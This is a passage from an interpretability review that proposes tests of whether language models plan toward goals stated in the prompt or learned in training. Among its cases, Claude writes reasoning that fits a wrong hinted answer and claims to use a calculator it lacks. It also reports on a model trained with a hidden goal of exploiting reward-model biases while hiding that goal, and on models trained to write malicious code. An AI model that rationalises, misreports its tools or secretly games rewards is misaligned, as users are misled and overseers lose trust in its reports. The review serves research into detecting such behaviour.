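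1. Compare the states at the line break to see whether each represents its own target.
2. Give both runs the same opening for the second line, such as "Upon the", and compare the probabilities of the next word.
3. Repeat the "green" run, but replace the representation of "green" at the line break with the representation of "rabbit" from the other run.

If the model plans with this representation, the third part should make the middle of the line suit "rabbit", even though the instruction still asks for "green". Let $p(w\mid o,r)$ be the probability of the next word $w$ under objective $o$ and representation $r$. The share of the objective's effect that passes through the representation is then

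$$\text{share}=\frac{p(w\mid o_1,r_1)-p(w\mid o_1,r_2)}{p(w\mid o_1,r_1)-p(w\mid o_2,r_2)}$$

For instance, if "meadow" had a probability of 12% in the "green" run, 2% in the "rabbit" run and 4% after the replacement, the share would be (12 − 4)/(12 − 2), or 80%.

The model could be using the objective even if the share is low, because later positions can read the instruction directly, much as Qwen3 models look up a rhyme near the end of a line. To test whether the state at the line break is enough, researchers could also block attention from the second line to the instruction. They would need a control prompt that mentions "green" without asking for it, because the mention alone may activate the same representation.

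No published study seems to have run the whole test, but two Anthropic studies cover parts of it. One changes an answer suggested in the prompt and suppresses the features involved, and the other changes an instruction while the model copies a fixed sentence.

### An answer supplied as a hint

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. Claude can't calculate this cosine, at least not directly. The prompt also said that the person asking had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote out its reasoning, gave the cosine as 0.8 and arrived at 4.

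According to the attribution graph, the 0.8 came from the hint. Features for the "4" in the hint, for "5" and for dividing by 5 together activated features for the result of 4 / 5, which promoted the digit "8". The "5" came partly from the question and partly from Claude's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5". So Claude reversed the last step of the calculation to find a cosine that would give the suggested answer.

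The number alone wouldn't show this. If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so a good guess would have looked the same. The case for backward reasoning depends on what happened when the researchers changed something:

- Suppressing the features for "4", for "5" or for dividing by 5 moved Claude's response away from 0.8.
- Suppressing the features for the result of 4 / 5, or those that promote "8", made responses beginning with "8" less likely.
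- When the researchers suggested a different answer, Claude consistently wrote reasoning that ended at the new one.

A second problem required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can work out from the square root of 64. Claude always computed 8 and reached the correct result despite the suggested answer, though with some second-guessing. In a third case, Claude had to find the same cosine without a suggested answer. It claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The three cases suggest that Claude worked backwards when it had a suggested answer and no way to compute its own.

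This is good evidence of backward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it, because the "4" influences an earlier number that makes "4" the correct result. It is weaker evidence that Claude carried a plan in its hidden states. The hint stays in the prompt, so Claude can read it again when it needs the cosine and doesn't need a plan before then. Claude also doesn't need to store the target for the final step, because 5 × 0.8 is 4 with or without the hint.

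In similar cases, models write explanations to fit a suggested wrong answer, and Maar and colleagues cite this as evidence of implicit planning. They argue that the model must be considering the suggested answer before it writes the explanation. But the model could also use the suggestion at each step without having chosen that answer in advance.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) offers some evidence that models decide early to follow a hint in the prompt. Its probes detected hint-following reasoning from a model's activations before the model had written any of that reasoning. The probes may have detected an early decision to follow the hint, or they may have detected the difficulty of the question. Claude followed the hint only on the problem it couldn't solve, so a probe could predict hint-following from difficulty without detecting a plan.

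Lindsey and colleagues also can't explain why Claude attends to the hint. They suggest that features related to sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) or to using hints might be involved, but attribution graphs don't explain attention. This matters because the hint isn't the objective. The person asked for a calculation and mentioned an answer, and Claude wrote towards that answer. The experiment shows that Claude can treat something in the prompt as a target, but not that it does so because the person asked for it.

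To test whether the number's role in the conversation matters, the prompt could say that the person got 4, that they got 4 but made a mistake, or that 4 is the exercise number. If Claude wrote 0.8 in all three cases, the number's presence would be enough, but if it did so only in the first, the number's role would matter.

### What an instruction changes while the text stays the same

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, comes closest to changing only the objective. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting that hung crookedly on a wall. When Claude was partway through writing "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes ranked near the top. In the last few layers, the top result was instead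 the rest of "crookedly", which Claude was about to write.

In another version, Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same position, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number is in the prompt, so Claude didn't copy them from it.

The target concepts almost never appeared without an instruction. When models were told to think about them, the concepts appeared in a substantial fraction of trials, and generally more often in larger models. When models were told to ignore a concept, it appeared much less often, but still sometimes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models can change their activations when an instruction or incentive calls on them to "think about" a concept.

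However, mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so some of the effect may come from the word rather than the request. A control prompt therefore mentions "green" without asking for it.

In another experiment in the lens study, the prompts didn't name the concept. Claude read the same passage after each of two questions. The first asked it to predict the next word, which had to be an adjective, and the second asked which part of speech that word would be. "Adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage after the second question and at none after the first. Since only the question changed, it must have caused the difference.

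Yet Claude also predicted an adjective when the question was only about the next word, and the lens showed no label for the grammatical property it was using. This limits the lens's use in a test of planning, because a model might prepare for an animal or an adjective without "animal" or "adjective" appearing in the lens's output.

These experiments show that an objective can change what a model represents while its output stays the same. They can't show that the representation shapes the output, because the model either has to copy the sentence or only reads the passage. A follow-up experiment could let Claude write its own sentence while thinking about citrus fruits, and tell it in only half of the trials to end the sentence with "orange".

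Researchers would also have to block only the representation in question. Anthropic reports that Claude lost its higher-order functions when researchers kept it from using this whole set of representations.

### Required words and set lengths

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, studied constraints stated in the prompt more directly. They used nine kinds of instruction, such as including a certain word, avoiding one, or writing a set number of words or characters. They trained probes for three instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, to predict whether a response followed the instruction.

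Before the response began, the best linear probes were about 50% accurate, the same as guessing. Once it began, their accuracy rose sharply and stayed at 85% to 95%, peaking at the token that marks the end of the response. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor a constraint as they write and don't plan for it in advance.

The result may be weak evidence about planning because of how the researchers appear to have built the data. The paper gives a correct and an incorrect response for each instruction. For the instruction to write a sentence with the word "house", the correct response is "I live in a tiny house" and the incorrect one is "The rent is too high". Some of the responses came from existing datasets, so the models under test can't have written all of them.

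If both responses follow the same prompt, the hidden states before the response are identical, so no probe on those states could tell the two cases apart, even if the model had planned. To test for planning, researchers would have to use each model's own responses and probe for something more specific than success, such as where "house" will appear.

A set length is a different kind of target because it fixes where the text ends, not its content. A model could meet it by counting as it writes and stopping at the right point. *LARFT* (2026), a study of length instructions, tries to separate this from planning by probing at both ends of the response. Information about the length so far is available from layer 2 at the last token, while information about the final length appears only around layer 10 at the first token. *LARFT* interprets the first-token result as a sign that the model has already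 selected a length.

If the prompt states the required length, though, the probe at the first token may only be decoding that number. A stricter test would check whether the probe can predict which responses to the same request turn out too long or too short. If it could, it would have found information about the model's own output and not just about the instruction.

There is also some causal evidence on length. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found that attention outputs in the lower layers play a key part in controlling length, partly separately from meaning. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found a direction that lengthens or shortens Llama-3.1-8B's answers to maths problems. Its probe's estimate of the remaining length also jumped by over 70 tokens on average when a model wrote "Wait", which suggests that the model revises its estimate as it writes rather than fixing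 a length at the start.

Prompts that require a particular last word or final sentence would be the closest equivalent to the rhyme experiments, but no one seems to have published a study of a model's internals in either case. Such a study should be fairly easy, since the steering and patching methods used for couplets would work with few changes.

### Block-stacking with a goal state

A model has to do more when the prompt states a goal, because the prompt doesn't contain the steps. *Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) looked for early representations of those steps in Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle. The prompt describes starting and goal arrangements of coloured blocks, and the model may move one block at a time. In one example, white is on gray, gray on red, and red on blue, while black and green stand alone. The goal has gray on black and red still on blue. The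 shortest plan is to pick up white, put it on the table, pick up gray and put it on black.

The researchers fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, on shortest plans. On the hardest problems, with six blocks and six steps, the models got the whole plan right 61% and 63% of the time. The analysis used 400 of these problems that the models had solved.

To find out which parts of the prompt influenced each move, the researchers multiplied each attention score $A$ by the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to it, and added up the results over the heads $h$ in each layer $\ell$:

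$$I_\ell=\Big|\sum_h A_{h,\ell}\odot\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{h,\ell}}\Big|$$

The value is high where the model attends strongly and a change in attention would affect the prediction. The goal description had high values at all six steps, and recent moves had higher values than early ones, so the stated goal seems to guide every move. But a model that attends to the goal at every step has less need to carry a plan from one step to the next.

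Men and colleagues then trained probes to predict later moves. At the first step, a probe predicted the block named in the sixth step with 0.51 accuracy, compared with about 0.17 for a random guess among six colours. Accuracy rose as the sixth step came closer. The researchers conclude that the models represent a few future decisions.

The goal description alone could account for part of this. A final move usually puts a block in its goal position, and in the printed example only black and blue have a block on top of them in the goal. A guess between those two would be right half the time. The figure of 0.51 is also the highest the probes reached, and it comes from only 80 test problems. A baseline given the two arrangements but no hidden states would show how much the models add.

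Men and colleagues also tried to show that the models use this information. They blocked attention to the colours in all earlier moves, then made one move visible again. Unblocking only the second move raised the probability of the correct sixth move by 0.24. Men and colleagues take this as causal proof that the models aren't greedy, or considering only the next move. But even a greedy player needs to know where earlier moves left the blocks, so the test shows that the models use the history, but not that they look ahead.

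Changing only the goal would be more informative. Suppose the goal is to put the white block from the example on the black one. The shortest plan begins by picking up white. If black also has to be on green, the plan begins by picking up black, because white would otherwise be in the way. Both plans end with white on black, but a model that solves both problems must change its first move in response to the extra requirement. Researchers could then look for the representation that causes this change and swap it between the two prompts.

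Newer work has studied what such models represent but has not made this comparison. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that fine-tuning on valid move sequences lets a linear probe read some facts about the current state and whether a move is valid. The hidden states may separate valid from invalid moves even when the output probabilities don't, which is another case where a probe can read information that the model may not use.

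*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave a model a goal location in a grid world. Probes recovered the goal location and sequences of several planned moves. The researchers had prompted the model to reason as well as act, so it may already have written down some of what the probes found.

Path-finding on star-shaped graphs gives the clearest behavioural evidence, because the correct first step on the same graph depends on the goal. In the earlier example with start node 4, the answer begins with 8 if the goal is 7, but with 9 if the goal is 3. A model that does better than chance must be using the stated goal to choose its first step. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) found that models can learn to do this over more steps than Bachmann and Nagarajan's results suggested, but over far fewer than the 15 or more that small models reach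 after practice on gradually harder problems. These results show that a stated goal can determine an early step, though the models were trained on the task and the results don't identify the representation involved.

### A goal that came from training

A goal learned in training can also influence a model's output when the prompt doesn't mention it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The model was trained on texts about a fictional study of these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit some of them, and it started exploiting others that it had only read about. It also learned not to mention the biases, because the training penalised it when it did.

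Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represents these biases. In ordinary text, it was active almost only where the text discussed the fictional study or its biases. It was also active on all 100 short prompts that they formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant, but without that format it was active on only one of them, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. The prompts had nothing to do with reward models, so the format must have been enough to activate the feature.

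The researchers tested three behaviours by suppressing this feature and related ones:

| Behaviour | Did training directly teach it? | Effect of suppressing the bias features |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | No | Probability falls from about 48% to about 12% |
| Ending an answer about law schools with advice to call 9-1-1 or to vote | Voting only | Calling falls from 42% to 6%, voting from 56% to 0% |
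| Naming chocolate as the best ingredient for soup | Yes | The answer changes to "vegetables" |

The chocolate answer depended less on the bias features than the other two answers did. Several routes led directly from ordinary cooking features to "chocolate", which suggests that training had also taught the model a habit that doesn't depend on the wider goal. The extra verse is better evidence of a goal, since the model was never trained to write such a verse.

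This isn't yet evidence of planning. In the graph for the extra verse, the bias features combine with poetry features to promote "And", the first word of the verse. The researchers don't report that the model represented the verse before it finished the poem, or that it adapted the poem to prepare for the verse. The model may have a constant tendency to seek high scores from reward models and act on it only when an opportunity arises.

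The lens study found traces of trained goals in the same kind of representation that instructions can change. In a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, the lens showed "reward" and "bias", and in one trained to write malicious code it showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the representations of these words largely reversed the improvement. Training can therefore add content to these representations that affects behaviour, although this experiment didn't test planning either.

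### One-off plans and lasting goals

This evidence can be interpreted in two ways. The prompt may supply the target, with the plan lasting only until the model finishes the output that depends on it. Or the same mechanisms might also serve goals that training has fixed.

Most of the evidence on actual plans fits a one-off plan, which the model makes for a single prompt and then drops. Claude's calculation followed whichever answer the prompt hinted at. In Gemma2 9B, the feature for rhymes with "night" stopped being active once the rhyme was complete. To establish this more generally, researchers would need to run the test that changes only the objective on many kinds of instruction. They would also need to show that the target's representation disappears once the model has met the objective, and that no other target recurs across unrelated prompts.

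A model could still have a lasting goal even if each plan ends with the output. The weights stay the same between conversations, and they can produce the same goal representation each time, as they did on the 100 assistant prompts.

To show that a model plans toward a trained goal, researchers would need a case where the prompt doesn't mention the target, the model represents it early, and the words in between lead up to it. The model with the hidden goal would be a good candidate. Researchers could suppress its bias features while it writes a poem, stopping before the extra verse begins. If the poem changed in ways that made the verse fit less well, the goal would have shaped the text leading up to the verse. If only the verse disappeared, there would be no sign of backward planning.

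The lens results suggest that prompted and trained goals can use the same kind of representation, but the parts of the model that turn a target into suitable earlier words may still differ. In Qwen3, Hanna and Ameisen found separate preparatory features for articles, verbs and rhymes. Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes for one kind of instruction transferred poorly to others, and did best between tasks that need similar skills. To test whether prompted and trained goals share machinery, researchers could identify the attention heads that carry a target stated in the prompt, then block those heads while a model pursues a trained goal. If the model still prepared for its target, the trained goal would have to use a different route.
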